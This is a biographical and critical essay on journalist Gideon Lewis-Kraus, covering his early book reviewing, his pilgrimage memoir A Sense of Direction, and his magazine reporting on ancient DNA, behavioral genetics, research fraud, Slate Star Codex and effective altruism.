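# The career and writing of Gideon Lewis-Kraus

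## Education, early criticism and the magazines he has written for

Gideon Lewis-Kraus is an American journalist and critic who has been a staff writer at *The New Yorker* since 2020. Many readers who follow artificial intelligence know him from *What Is Claude? Anthropic Doesn't Know, Either*, his 2026 article on the AI company Anthropic and its researchers' attempts to understand their chatbot, Claude. The host of an interview about the article, carried that February by Texas Public Radio (2026), introduced him as a journalist who had spent months inside the company. Some readers will know him from earlier work, such as a 2016 feature on Google's AI researchers, a 2020 article on the blog Slate Star Codex, or a 2022 article on the philosopher Will MacAskill and effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good.

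Before he turned to these subjects, Lewis-Kraus spent about ten years after college writing mainly about books, and he often reported on the places where people teach, store and sell them.

### Stanford, Rorty and the book reviews

Lewis-Kraus grew up in New Jersey and graduated from the Pingry School, a private school there, in 1998 and from Stanford University in 2002. He was the last research assistant to Richard Rorty, one of the most widely read American philosophers of the time. Rorty thought philosophers had wasted much effort asking whether beliefs accurately represent reality, and wanted them to ask which ways of talking are worth having. Lewis-Kraus edited Rorty's *Philosophy as Cultural Politics*, a collection of late papers. With Arnie Eisen, a scholar of Judaism, he also edited the third volume of *Sacred Order/Social Order* by Philip Rieff, a sociologist best known for his work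 on Freud.

It is hard to say how much Rorty influenced Lewis-Kraus's journalism. Lewis-Kraus published an essay on him in the magazine *n+1* in 2009. He has also often written about groups with their own vocabulary, but so have many reporters who haven't read any philosophy.

Lewis-Kraus's work editing philosophers did not cover his rent. He told Harper's in an interview about *A Sense of Direction* (2012) that in San Francisco he worked for a long time as a bibliographer, then for minimum wage in a bookstore and as a copyeditor, and spent one summer at the headquarters of The Gap writing copy for newspaper circulars. He also reviewed books. His own list of publications has sixteen entries from before 2007, and fourteen of them are about books or their authors, including pieces on Joan Didion for the *Los Angeles Times*, Haruki Murakami for the *San Francisco Chronicle* and the psychoanalyst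 Adam Phillips for the *New York Times*.

In 2006 alone he wrote seven reviews for six publications. One, for The Nation, was of *The Lost*, Daniel Mendelsohn's memoir of trying to find out what happened to six relatives in the Holocaust. Lewis-Kraus's reviewing made him a finalist for the Nona Balakian Citation for Excellence in Reviewing, which the National Book Critics Circle gives to one of its members, but he lost to Steven G. Kellman.

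Biographies of Lewis-Kraus give different years for his selection as a National Book Critics Circle award finalist. The literary quarterly VQR lists him as a 2007 finalist, while the Circle lists him under 2006. He was a finalist for the 2006 award, which the Circle settled in early 2007. Heltzel (2007), in *Found in The Lost* on the Circle's own site, was still discussing the 2006 finalists in February 2007, and *NBCC Finalists*, a list posted by the writer Clifford Garstang, gives 8 March as the date for announcing the winners.

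That year, at 27, he left San Francisco for Berlin on a Fulbright, a US government fellowship for study and work abroad. In a 2012 interview, *The Restless Wanderings of Gideon Lewis-Kraus*, Meghan Dailey asked him about the privilege of such an untethered life. He answered that he had supported himself throughout with the fellowship and magazine work, and estimated that he spent about eight thousand dollars in his first year in Berlin. The city became his base for the journeys in his 2012 memoir, *A Sense of Direction*.

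### A convention, a library and a book fair

By then he had published the essay that first got him noticed, *In the Penthouse of the Ivory Tower*, which appeared in the literary magazine *The Believer* in 2004. It is a reported feature about the 119th annual convention of the Modern Language Association (MLA), the professional body for American professors of literature and languages.

The essay opens two days after Christmas, with Lewis-Kraus crossing southern Arizona by car with a man he has just met, "Charlie, the punk professor", who will be his guide and interpreter for four days in San Diego. They stop in Yuma so that Charlie can buy Cheetos, which his wife lets him eat only when he is more than a hundred miles from home and their five-year-old. Charlie talks about Marxism and Foucault. Lewis-Kraus admits that he could once talk fluently about such things but no longer understands most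 of what he hears.

Lewis-Kraus then turns to 1883, when American humanities professors could teach little besides Greek and Latin, and Shakespeare was considered decadent because his work was in English and enjoyable. Forty professors founded the association to change that, and they quickly succeeded. After a single paragraph of this history, told with jokes, he returns to Charlie, now identified as Assistant Professor Charles L. Bertsch of the University of Arizona. Charlie had offered to pick him up at the Phoenix airport, saying it was on his way. While waiting there, Lewis-Kraus looked at a map and found that Charlie's home in Tucson was 116 miles away, and that perhaps 50 of those miles were in the direction of San Diego. Charlie was also ninety minutes late because he had stopped to resend some graduate-school recommendations that might have been lost in the mail.

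By the third paragraph, a reader has gathered from the mileage that literature professors are decent people with badly organized lives, though nobody argues this. It also helps that the narrator knows enough theory to see what he is missing, so he can ask an outsider's questions without sneering at the answers. He makes this attitude explicit in a passage that readers quoted in the MetaFilter thread *In the penthouse of the Ivory Tower* (2004). When someone tells him that the convention-goers are "a bunch of sitting ducks", he replies that he had not been planning to shoot at them.

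Academics noticed his essay in *The Believer*. *What for are English professors?* (2004), a post on the scholars' group blog Crooked Timber, drew comments about it. One commenter thought the part on the stupidity of humanities publishing was pretty well done for an outsider. Another, new to the magazine, copied out Charlie's joke about the conference hotel, which has one modern tower and one postmodern tower, and wondered whether this was what people meant by dropping the snark. The essay lasted longer than most magazine pieces do. Three Percent, the blog of Open Letter, a small translation press at the University of Rochester, reposted it every year, including in *Rocking MLA Like It's 2004* (2012), which granted that it was juvenilia.

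Lewis-Kraus's essay *A World in Three Aisles*, published in *Harper's* in May 2007, describes the Prelinger Library in San Francisco. Megan and Rick Prelinger arranged the library by their own scheme instead of a standard classification, so that visitors would keep finding things they had not come for. Much of the essay is about the internet. In a passage that the blogger behind Decorabilia's *A World in Three Aisles* (2007) picked out as a favorite, Lewis-Kraus argues that the internet's promise lies less in the quantity of information than in individuals' ability to arrange it their own way, as the Prelingers do with books. On this view, a blogger is "an amateur experimental librarian". The argument suits the internet of 2007, when people kept blogs and lists of links, better than one in which software chooses most of what people see. Even so, the Sitterwerk, a Swiss art library with its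 own unconventional arrangement, republished the essay in 2024.

He published two more reports in *Harper's* in 2009. One was about medical-marijuana growers in northern California. The other, "The Last Book Party", was the March cover story, about the October 2008 Frankfurt Book Fair, where publishers and agents from around the world meet to trade book rights. Near the start, in a passage that Splice Today quoted in *When Will the Publishing Industry Get a Clue?* (2009), he describes the publishers of the past as leisured gentlemen with family money who were content with a profit of 3 to 5 percent. By 2008 large corporations owned the big houses, and people at the fair feared that the corporations would lose interest.

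Lewis-Kraus told Carolyn Kellogg of the Los Angeles Times, in *Harper's paean to publishing* (2009), that he wanted to convey publishing's culture through a few of its most striking characters, and to suggest that the culture would survive even if the corporations sold up. He described people's clothes when he thought they matched the impression the person made. In one scene he translates a German newspaper profile aloud for its subject, the literary agent Andrew Wylie, and softens "greediest" man at the fair to "most ambitious". Kellogg asked why he could print the word but not say it. He replied that it is always easier in print, and that if he had said it to Wylie's face he would have had no story to tell.

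The book trade enjoyed the piece, with some teasing. *The Frankfurt experience, captured in florid prose*, in the Canadian trade magazine Quill and Quire, repeated his description of Wylie as a "fist of virile elegance" and judged it about right. Lewis-Kraus had also presented Markus Dohle, the new head of Random House, as "the printer", a man from outside the culture and not committed to its future, but he conceded in the interview with Kellogg that he had never heard Dohle speak. Dohle went on to run Random House, and then the larger company formed by its 2013 merger with Penguin, until the end of 2022. Some corporate owners have sold up since 2009, but the wholesale exit Lewis-Kraus envisaged has not happened, so the main claim of the piece remains untested.

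Kellogg also asked whom he was writing for, and Lewis-Kraus said he had aimed to keep the interest of both readers who knew the publishing world and those who knew nothing about it. He had written about the MLA in the same way, with a guide for newcomers and jokes for insiders.

### What the magazine titles mean

Before *The New Yorker* hired him, Lewis-Kraus was a contributing editor at *Harper's*, a contributing writer at *Wired* and a writer at large at the *New York Times Magazine*. People with these titles write for a magazine regularly, often while working for others, and a contributing editor usually does no editing. His biography doesn't date the three positions, but his list of publications shows when he was writing for each magazine. His work for *Harper's* runs from 2007 to 2015. His first article for *Wired*, on famous internet cats, appeared in 2012, and his last in 2020. He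 wrote for the *Times Magazine* from 2012 to 2019, most heavily after 2014. He also wrote two short pieces for *The New Yorker*'s website in 2013, seven years before he joined the staff.

Biographies differ on his title at the *Times Magazine*. VQR calls him a contributing writer, but "writer-at-large" is better supported, since he uses it, as do The Believer and the notes to a podcast interview, Chartable's *Episode 31*. VQR may have recorded an earlier title, as the one essay of his that it published, on Baku, dates from 2016. It may also have worded the title loosely.

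In practice, the titles meant he worked for many editors at once. He lists thirteen pieces in six outlets for 2016, and seven for 2023, all in *The New Yorker*.

Alongside these posts, he teaches a reporting seminar in Columbia University's graduate writing program and has been a fellow of New America, a Washington think tank that supports writers working on long projects. New America's roster lists him in the class of 2017 with the journalists George Packer and Patrick Radden Keefe.

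### Sorting the list by subject

Since the Anthropic article, "technology writer" has been the natural label for him. The table below sorts the entries on his own list for 2016, 2023 and 2025 by subject to check whether the label fits. Each entry counts once, and a piece about a book counts under books even when the book's author runs a technology company.

| Subject | 2016 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
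| Technology and its business | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Books, television and ideas | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Politics and activism | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Science, medicine and society | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Travel and food | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 13 | 7 | 8 |

Six of the 28 entries are about technology. Four are from 2016 and cover Google's AI researchers, broadband in public housing, a Japanese hotel with robot staff, and the venture capital bubble. The other two are from 2023 and cover surveillance of truck drivers and the trial of Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

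The sorting involves some judgment, and a more generous count would add the 2016 article on the investor Peter Thiel's support for Donald Trump, a review of Michael Lewis's book about Bankman-Fried, a review of a book by the head of the software company Palantir, and a piece on why some ideas spread online and others do not. That makes ten out of 28, still little more than a third. In 2025 he was writing about Rebecca West, serial killers, the history of capitalism and falling birth rates, a mix that looks more like his early reviewing than a technology correspondent's work.

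Counting titles gives a note on olive oil in coffee the same weight as an investigation that took months, so it understates the subjects on which he has spent the most time. The count also leaves out the Anthropic article, because his list stops at 2025. He was still a staff writer at *The New Yorker* when that article came out, and Texas Public Radio introduced him as one in February 2026.

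## A Sense of Direction and his account of why he reports

Lewis-Kraus's memoir, *A Sense of Direction: Pilgrimage for the Restless and the Hopeful*, came out in May 2012. In it he makes three religious pilgrimages, though he is not religious: across northern Spain, around the Japanese island of Shikoku, and to a rabbi's tomb in Uman, Ukraine. The idea connecting them is that free choice can paralyze a person, and following a route somebody else laid down can be a relief.

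### Berlin and the yellow arrows

Lewis-Kraus told Harper's that when he worked odd jobs in San Francisco, he rarely asked why he had just spent an hour writing about denim, because he needed to pay the rent. In Berlin, he said, the rent was so low that he no longer had that reason, and he began to wonder whether he was making the most of each hour.

He also had a private reason for wanting to be free. His father, a former rabbi, had come out as gay at 46 and left the marriage. Lewis-Kraus took this as a warning against settling down too early, and thought that if he did whatever he wanted in his twenties, he would have nothing to regret in his forties. *Walking and Talking*, a short notice of the book in Interview, calls the plan a "preemptive strike". The plan led him to many parties and gallery openings but left him as undecided as before. He writes that when people in Berlin say the city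 is "over", they mean that they hoped to become someone else there and haven't.

During several days of partying in Estonia, Lewis-Kraus and the writer Tom Bissell agreed to walk the Camino de Santiago, the medieval Catholic pilgrimage route across Spain. Peter Manseau, who had walked part of the route himself, reviewed the memoir for Bookforum in *The Walking Cure*, which quotes Lewis-Kraus's hope that the trip would be "a redemptive exercise in pointless direction". Manseau gives the distance as 900 kilometers (about 560 miles), NPR as 550 miles, and Dailey as 500. The walk took 39 days, according to BookPage.

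Walkers on the Camino get up, follow yellow arrows and find a bed. Each day's progress is plain, so they stop wondering whether this is the best use of their time. It also helps that the walk is a little absurd. Nobody could defend it as efficient, so there is no point in worrying about whether it is. In a scene that Manseau quotes, Lewis-Kraus admits that a car would cover his and Bissell's long, hot day's walk to Pamplona in fifteen or twenty minutes, and Bissell says he would take the bus if he were alone. In *Gideon Lewis-Kraus*, an interview with the arts magazine Emaho, Lewis-Kraus added that the Camino suits people who would feel self-indulgent spending the same month on a beach.

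He also had company on the walk. Bissell's feet blistered badly, and Lewis-Kraus changed his bandages and sometimes carried his pack. They argued, and they joined other walkers who were also at some turning point. Lewis-Kraus draws on the anthropologist Victor Turner, who studied liminality, the condition of people who have left one stage of life and not yet entered the next.

Most pilgrimage memoirs end at the destination, which Lewis-Kraus told Dailey he found disingenuous. He said that a writer who claims to have been reborn in Santiago is lying, but one who reports that he got there and stopped walking has no ending. He solved this by continuing the story past the destination. In the Denver Public Library's catalog, the chapter list shows a chapter in ordinary cities after each pilgrimage, and the first of these begins back in Berlin. *A Sense of Direction by Gideon Lewis-Kraus*, a review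 in The Rumpus, points out that he realizes at once that he can't stay there. His relief had ended at about the same time as the arrows he was following, so he looked for another route.

### Shikoku, alone

People he met on the Camino had told him about a circuit of 88 Buddhist temples on Shikoku. Dailey gives its length as 745 miles and NPR as 900. His grandfather Max joined him for the start and compared it to a pilgrimage along the side of Route 17 in Paramus, New Jersey, a line that the reviewer for the literary site Full Stop enjoyed. After that Lewis-Kraus was mostly alone, in the rain, beside traffic. He told NPR that he went weeks without talking to anyone. Halfway round he gave up his purist objection to headphones.

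The book's idea runs into difficulty on Shikoku, where the route was as fixed as the one in Spain but he was miserable. In an interview from about 2014, he told Bookanista that he had gone to Japan hoping for the same spontaneous community of fellow sufferers and found hardly anybody there. So the arrows probably didn't account for all the relief he felt in Spain, and some of it must have come from the other walkers.

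His brother Micah raised a second objection by email. When Lewis-Kraus complained about his feet and his loneliness, Micah reminded him that he had chosen to do this, and that every day he didn't come home he was choosing it again. Micah is right, and his point limits what any pilgrimage can do for a person with too much freedom. Secular pilgrims on a set route don't have to decide where to walk each day, but they still have to decide whether to stay, because they can always fly home.

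Lewis-Kraus seems to have felt this as anger at the people who wrote his guidebooks. He rails at them through both long walks, but when he leaves a guidebook behind on Shikoku, he is distraught and goes back to the previous temple for it. He told Bookanista that the rage was real but that he played it as comedy, the way Beckett railed against an absent God. He said that anyone who writes a guidebook takes responsibility for other people's sense of where they are, and that he felt betrayed when the writers got it wrong.

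### Uman and the father

His editor suggested the third trip. He had already made a Christian pilgrimage and a Buddhist one, and when he mentioned over lunch that his father was a gay rabbi, she said such things come in threes. He thought it was a terrible idea because he had not had a successful trip with his father in more than ten years. Then he read about Uman, where tens of thousands of strictly observant Hasidic Jews gather each Rosh Hashanah, the Jewish New Year, at the tomb of the mystic Nachman of Breslov. The pilgrimage took only a few days, and Micah agreed to come as peacemaker.

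Unlike Lewis-Kraus and the walkers in Spain, who had too many choices and wanted somebody to take a few away, the Hasidim he met in Uman had rules for most of the day. They had come for a short holiday from those rules and would go home to obey them with fresh energy. He told Emaho that this made them more like tourists than pilgrims, although they were the only explicitly religious pilgrims in the book. By then he had given up his initial belief that pilgrims have a higher motive than tourists.

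He gives up a second distinction because of his father. For years his father had explained his life as a matter of necessity, saying that he first had to live as a straight man and later had to stop. Lewis-Kraus heard this as an excuse. *My dad's 30-year coming out* (Lewis-Kraus, 2012), an excerpt that Salon ran that May, describes their conversation in a ruined Jewish cemetery in Uman, where Lewis-Kraus tried to get a final version of his father's account. He expected to hear regret. His father's absences and tempers would at least make sense if he had spent those years longing to be elsewhere. But his father said he had no regrets and had wanted the marriage and the children too.

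That left Lewis-Kraus with two conflicting wishes. He wanted his father to say "I did this because I felt like it", since that would be an example of someone deciding how to live. He also wanted his father to say that he'd had to do it, because then nobody had hurt the family by choice. In the end, he doubts that the two statements are very different. He calls what lies behind both a "pretext", a reason that one's community will accept. He told Bookanista that a medieval peasant who wanted to leave home said that God commanded it.

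This is a persuasive account of motives but a less persuasive one of responsibility. A man may not know whether he acted from duty or desire, but the people around him suffer the consequences either way. Lewis-Kraus partly concedes this in the excerpt, where he writes that he still doesn't believe his father has reckoned with how others suffered. But he does accept that his father's changing stories, which he had always taken for evasions, were attempts to understand his own life.

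Lewis-Kraus originally planned *A Sense of Direction* as an impersonal book about why secular people had taken up religious walks. Then, on the train from Kiev to Berlin, he wrote 25,000 words in 24 hours and sent them off without rereading them. His editor liked them but told him that he couldn't switch to memoir three-quarters of the way through, so he went back and put his father into the earlier chapters. He had left out, for instance, that he and his father spoke for the first time in two years just before he reached Santiago.

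### What reviewers made of it

In February 2012 the reviewer for Publishers Weekly called *A Sense of Direction* "scintillating" and praised its descriptions and its "shaggy-dog philosophizing", but complained of navel-gazing and too much about Lewis-Kraus's father. Bob Blaisdell, in the Christian Science Monitor, took about a hundred pages to realize that he liked the book very much. Several reviewers compared it to Elizabeth Gilbert's bestseller *Eat, Pray, Love*, usually to say that it was cleverer.

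Lewis-Kraus's favorite review seems to have been the Irish novelist Colm Tóibín's in the *Guardian*. Lewis-Kraus told Bookanista that Tóibín had walked the Camino and called that section supremely accurate. Tóibín was also the first to notice that the narrator is slightly unreliable on purpose.

The harshest review came from Vinton Rafe McCabe, in the New York Journal of Books that May. He described a young man who wasted his Fulbright money in Berlin bars and then went walking out of boredom, and he proposed "Enlightenment for the One Percent" as a better subtitle. Lewis-Kraus told Harper's that he had played up his idleness to dramatize a feeling, and that on top of his magazine work he was always reading and listened to hours of German podcasts a day. Hope Reese, in the Harvard Review, recognized the idleness as a pose but still thought he took it for granted that relatives can cross the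 world to spend time together. The A.V. Club's review, *Gideon Lewis-Kraus*, also described him as oblivious to his luck.

Lewis-Kraus partly answers the charge of privilege in the book, where his brother Micah accuses him of it to his face. He has less of an answer to the criticism about money, and because he exaggerates his own fecklessness as narrator, he can hardly object when a reviewer believes him.

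McCabe also disliked a scene in which Lewis-Kraus tells his father that he had never understood how hard his father's life had been, and then stops to write this down. Lewis-Kraus plainly knew how this looked, since he and Bissell spend much of the Camino competing over their notebooks, but joking about the habit doesn't excuse it. A better defense is that he needed the book as a pretext for the conversation. His father told him afterward that parts of the book had been very hard to read and that it had been redemptive for him.

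The reviewer for Full Stop made a different complaint, that three pilgrimages are not better than one, and found the Shikoku chapter slow. Manseau too would have preferred a shorter book about the two friends in Spain. The Shikoku chapter is necessary to the book's argument, because without it a reader might think that arrows are enough. But these reviewers were describing what the book was like to read, and nobody picked Shikoku as the best part. Manseau and Reese preferred the scenes with Bissell, while Full Stop and BookPage preferred the scenes with the father.

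### Contempt, and what reporting does about it

In 2012 Lewis-Kraus also gave an interview to Longform, a site devoted to long magazine journalism. A friend who writes fiction had told him that he wrung tenderness from absurdity, and he agreed. He added, "I am someone who can very easily be dismissive, or even contemptuous." Reporting a story, he said, especially one that turns out unexpectedly positive, lets him work through that and be more like the sympathetic person he would like to be in real life.

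If he means this, he begins his articles with contempt for the people in them and becomes sympathetic only after spending enough time with them. The memoir has examples of both stages. He belittles pilgrims who have walked less far than he has, and Bissell tells him that this is rude. He admits that he can ask a stranger for directions and sound as if he is calling the stranger an idiot. Blaisdell noticed that Lewis-Kraus usually gives the most perceptive lines to other people, and very often those lines are about his own faults. Readers can look for the same shift from contempt to sympathy in his later articles on rationalist bloggers or AI researchers.

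But a reporter who enjoys finding that people are better than they look may seek out such people, or may stop asking questions once he thinks well of them. Sympathy can be good for the writer without being accurate, so he has to show in the article what the subject did to earn it.

Lewis-Kraus told Bookanista that he likes nonfiction because it makes him accountable to descriptions that other people can check, and he traced this to growing up with someone who refused to be accountable. He is delighted when someone who was there says that he got it right. This is hard to reconcile with his exaggerated portrait of himself as an idler in Berlin, which he defended as a "particular version" of himself. Very few readers could check how he spent his afternoons there, though other walkers could check his account of the Camino.

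His working habits help keep the detail exact. He admits that he lets notes sit until he can't read them, so he makes himself write every day. In a list of tips for Bookanista, he recommends spending the last hour or two of each reporting day turning the most promising scenes into rough narrative, so that the first draft is a matter of cutting. On the Camino he did this in emails to fifty or sixty people, because he found an empty message less frightening than an empty document. He also advises writers to open with their most important insight, since saving it for the end produces pages of preamble. He warns that readers will notice insincerity even when they miss an allusion to Proust, which is presumably why he can't pretend to like people.

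Structure takes him longer. On a podcast listed by Chartable, during his years at the *New York Times Magazine*, he explained why one article there had taken months to organize. The memoir took even longer, and by his count he rewrote it completely ten or twelve times. He told Bookanista in 2014 that he was "pretty much done writing about myself", though he expected everything he did to have some first-person element.

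## Reporting on disputed science, the rationalists and effective altruism

Many of the long articles Lewis-Kraus has written since 2016 are about people who say they have discovered something important and opponents who doubt their evidence or motives. He tends to spend time with both sides. Courts, universities and better data have since settled some of these disputes. Others, which were partly about values, continue.

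An early example is his January 2016 *New York Times Magazine* article on the sociologist Alice Goffman. Goffman had spent six years among young Black men in Philadelphia who were avoiding the police, and her book about them, *On the Run*, made her famous. Critics then doubted some of its stories, which nobody could check because she had destroyed her field notes to protect the people she described. Because Goffman is white, the article was also about "who gets to speak for whom", as Longform summarized it. The University of Wisconsin denied her tenure in 2019, but nobody has established whether the doubted stories are true.

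### Old bones in Vanuatu

In a January 2019 cover story for the *Times Magazine*, Lewis-Kraus asked whether David Reich and his colleagues were claiming too much from their studies of ancient DNA. Reich, of Harvard Medical School, ran one of the field's leading laboratories. Geneticists had learned to extract DNA from very old skeletons, especially from the dense bone around the inner ear. By comparing it with the DNA of living people, they could work out who had moved where thousands of years ago.

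His main example was Vanuatu, a group of islands in the South Pacific. Spriggs (2019), an archaeologist who has dug there and published with Reich, explained the findings in a lecture at the National Museum of Australia. Reich's team recovered DNA from three skeletons, about 3,000 years old, in a cemetery at Teouma, and from a fourth in Tonga. They compared it with 778 modern samples, and the closest matches were indigenous people in Taiwan and the northern Philippines. But people in Vanuatu today have mainly Papuan ancestry, so later arrivals from the New Guinea region must have largely replaced the first settlers' ancestry with their own.

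Lewis-Kraus thought this story was too sweeping for so few bones to support. He reported that *Nature* had rejected the paper, then accepted it on appeal despite two reviewers' objections. He was also uneasy about how such findings affect people in Vanuatu, where some traditions say the first ancestors emerged from a stone or a coconut tree. The article ends in a painted cave, where a local man says quietly that spirits made the pictures.

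In *The Reich Backlash*, the blogger at Languagehat complained that this ranked folklore above DNA. When a commenter disagreed, the blogger admitted to exaggerating and said instead that Lewis-Kraus presents both sides without judging between them. Another commenter had a better objection, that Lewis-Kraus treated one man's opinions as representative of a very diverse country.

Reich (2019) replied within two days in *Letter in response to Jan. 17 article in The New York Times*. He agreed that his field had not yet dealt fully with the ethics of handling remains, or with the gap between a few large labs and everyone else. But he said that Lewis-Kraus had relied largely on anonymous critics and had not put most of their complaints to him. He understood the article to claim that his work was "indistinguishable from the racialized notions of the swashbuckling imperial era". In his view, ancient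 DNA has undermined those notions by showing that no human population is unmixed.

He then asked the editors to correct five statements. In *Five Corrections to The New York Times* (2019), he added that more than half of the hundred-odd claims the magazine's fact-checkers had sent him were wrong. He acknowledged that the fact-checkers had removed many of these errors, but the number was still high for an article about other people's standards of evidence.

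Reich's case is strongest on peer review. Lewis-Kraus counted three reviewers, two of them opposed, but *Nature* had added a fourth, who was very positive, to arbitrate the appeal. Reich is also convincing about the Teouma skeletons. Lewis-Kraus wrote that Reich claimed to have "conclusively demonstrated" that they had no Papuan ancestry, and treated a second paper as a retreat. The first paper estimated their Papuan ancestry at 3.4 percent, with a range of 0 to 11, and the second at 2.4 percent, with a range of 0.1 to 4.7. That is hardly a retreat, although only the second range rules out zero. Lewis-Kraus's evidence for the claim was his notes of an interview held after the second paper came out, and it is hard to see why Reich would have asserted then what he had just disproved. Such slips reflect badly on a writer who says he likes nonfiction because other people can check it.

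Two of Reich's other complaints are weaker. He quoted the paper's last sentence, which calls for more research, to show that he had never claimed the "final word" on the region, but bold papers often end that way. He also said that all his colleagues' work contradicted the idea that the field had turned from stories of mixture to stories of replacement. His own papers on Europe do describe mixture. But the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History had announced another team's study of Vanuatu under the headline *Ancient DNA Reveals Genetic Replacement Despite Language Continuity in the South Pacific*, so Lewis-Kraus didn't invent the tendency.

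Spriggs, whom Lewis-Kraus had interviewed, called the article a "hatchet job" and thought it used nothing he had said. But in the same lecture he confirmed some of its complaints about how the field works. He said two labs had published their 2018 results from Vanuatu as two papers, when one would have been better, because they couldn't agree whose junior researcher would be named first. He also said that geneticists were under heavy pressure to publish in one of about three journals.

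Further samples have confirmed Reich's outline of Vanuatu's history and indicate that the Papuan newcomers probably came from the island of New Britain. Who should control the bones is still unresolved, and Spriggs called the question intractable because one generation's consent does not count as another's.

### Genes and schooling

In September 2021 Lewis-Kraus wrote in *The New Yorker* about Kathryn Paige Harden, a psychologist at the University of Texas at Austin who studies how genetic differences relate to differences in people's lives. In her book *The Genetic Lottery*, published that month, she argues that nobody earns their genes, so people on the left who care about unearned advantage should also care about genetic luck.

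Much of the evidence comes from polygenic scores. Researchers examine the DNA of very many people and look for variants that are slightly more common among those who stayed longer in school. Each variant matters very little, so they add up the variants a person carries, giving more weight to those more strongly linked to schooling. The resulting score has some predictive value for groups, but not much for any one child.

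Longform's summary describes Harden's opponents as people on her left who assume that genes are irrelevant and people on her right who insist that they're everything, which puts her in the sensible middle. The headline, "Can Progressives Be Convinced That Genetics Matters?", also presupposes that she is right about the science and leaves open only whether the left can be persuaded.

But a critic can accept that genes matter and still distrust the scores. Parents who pass on a variant also bring up the child, so a score may partly measure the home. Researchers can test this by comparing siblings, who inherit their parents' variants at random. Among siblings, the link between score and schooling shrinks by roughly half. The remaining link is enough to refute the claim that genes are irrelevant, but it is much weaker than the raw scores suggest. It also doesn't settle what a government should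 do about schools, which is what most of Harden's readers were arguing about.

### U.F.O.s and doubtful data

Gideon Lewis-Kraus's April 2021 article on U.F.O.s described how the Pentagon came to take seriously a subject that had been a joke for decades. Two months later, US intelligence officials published a report on 144 sightings. They could explain only one, which was a deflating balloon. His website lists a follow-up on that report. In 2024, the Pentagon office responsible for the subject reported that it had found no evidence of alien technology. The taboo had lifted, as he reported, but official interest in a sighting doesn't mean that it was anything remarkable.

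In 2023 he wrote about Dan Ariely of Duke University and Francesca Gino of Harvard, two prominent researchers on dishonesty. Both had co-written a 2012 paper which claimed that people fill in forms more honestly if they sign at the top. Three behavioral scientists who write the blog Data Colada had found that in car-insurance data supplied by Ariely, about as many customers had driven 40,000 miles as 10,000, and none had driven more than 50,000, whereas real mileage is not spread so evenly. In data from one of Gino's experiments, they found rows that somebody appeared to have moved or altered.

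The journal retracted the paper in 2021. Ariely and Gino both deny faking anything, and nobody has publicly established who made up the insurance figures. Gino sued Harvard and the bloggers. A judge dismissed her defamation claims in 2024, the year Lewis-Kraus returned to the story. Harvard revoked her tenure in 2025.

### Slate Star Codex

By then he had also written about the rationalists, whose main claim was that they reasoned better than others. They are a network of bloggers and readers, many of them in the technology industry, who try to notice and correct their own errors in thinking. They often worry about the risks of AI. One of their favorite writers was a California psychiatrist who blogged at Slate Star Codex under his first and middle names, Scott Alexander.

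In 2020 Cade Metz, a reporter at the *New York Times*, was preparing an article about the blog and told Alexander that it would include his surname. Alexander said that patients shouldn't be able to look up their psychiatrist's daily thoughts, and that he feared for his safety. In June he replaced all 1,557 posts with a protest. He wrote in *Still Alive*, his account of the affair, that 513,000 people read the protest.

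Lewis-Kraus's article appeared in *The New Yorker* that July, before the *Times* had published anything. He presented the quarrel as part of a larger one between technology investors and the press, in which Alexander had become a mascot. He took the rationalists' ideas seriously and left out Alexander's surname. But he also suggested that Alexander might have deleted the blog because a reporter could easily have found something embarrassing.

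Most of the people he described accepted this. In *Scooped*, de Marco (2020) found that the blog's readers on Reddit were mostly positive, while reactions on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, were more mixed. *The Framers and the Framed*, an essay on the blog The Scholar's Stage, says that Lewis-Kraus's criticisms were effective because he had done his research. Years later Zack M. Davis, in *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Slate Star Codex*, told Metz that he and others had found *The New Yorker*'s coverage much fairer. These readers were judging an article about themselves and were bound to prefer a writer who kept the name out, but they also accepted criticism that they might easily have resented.

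In *Still Alive*, early in 2021, Alexander said that he had quit his job and would blog under his real name, Scott Siskind. He dismissed the theory that the *Times* had planned a hit piece from the start, apologized for sending a flood of email to one of its editors, and said he no longer had a quarrel with the paper because it had decided not to publish. When the *Times* published its article a few weeks later, Alexander called the coverage retaliation in *Statement on New York Times Article*. He complained, for instance, that Metz had linked him to Charles Murray's views on race and I.Q. by citing a post in which he had agreed with Murray about poverty.

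The essay on The Scholar's Stage also finds Metz's article misleading but rejects the idea that it was revenge. It blames reporters who arrive with a story already in mind. Alexander's name is now public, but rationalists commenting on Davis's interview were still arguing about whether publishing it had hurt him. He has done well on the newsletter service Substack, but he gave up a job first.

### The philosopher and the arithmetic

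Effective altruism overlaps with the rationalist community but began with different concerns. Its founders, the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill, wanted to do the most good, which at first mostly meant reducing poverty in poor countries and improving the treatment of farm animals. A donor might compare charities by how many lives each saved per dollar and pick one that handed out malaria nets.

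Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. It comes from applying the same arithmetic to people who don't exist yet. If a trillion people could live in the future as long as humanity survives, then cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million is worth a million lives on average, far more than most donors could save with nets. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six, and considers AI the largest single danger. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022) describes how longtermism moved from the fringe of the movement to the forefront, helped by MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*.

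Lewis-Kraus's profile of MacAskill appeared that August, as the book came out. He attributed the movement's turn from poverty to AI partly to argument and partly to money. The movement had begun with young people giving away their salaries, but it now had billionaire backers, including Sam Bankman-Fried of FTX. It spent more and more on recruiting, and one member told him, wincing, of "retreats to teach people how to run retreats". Carla Zoe Cremer, a critic within the movement, complained that everyone now had to listen to Bankman-Fried on public policy because he was good at crypto. Lewis-Kraus added that it seemed convenient for a group of philosophers and computer scientists to conclude that people in their own fields were best placed to save humanity.

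Dissidents had warned Lewis-Kraus that the leaders would say anything in public if it helped the cause. When MacAskill took him swimming in a freezing lake, he wondered whether even this was calculated, but he decided that MacAskill was sincere. He wrote that the movement could look from outside like a "chipper doomsday cult", but that its members were trying to allocate limited resources, a job that most governments do with "perhaps one thought too few". The joke reverses a line by the philosopher Bernard Williams, who said that a man who stops to work out whether he may save his drowning wife has had one thought too many.

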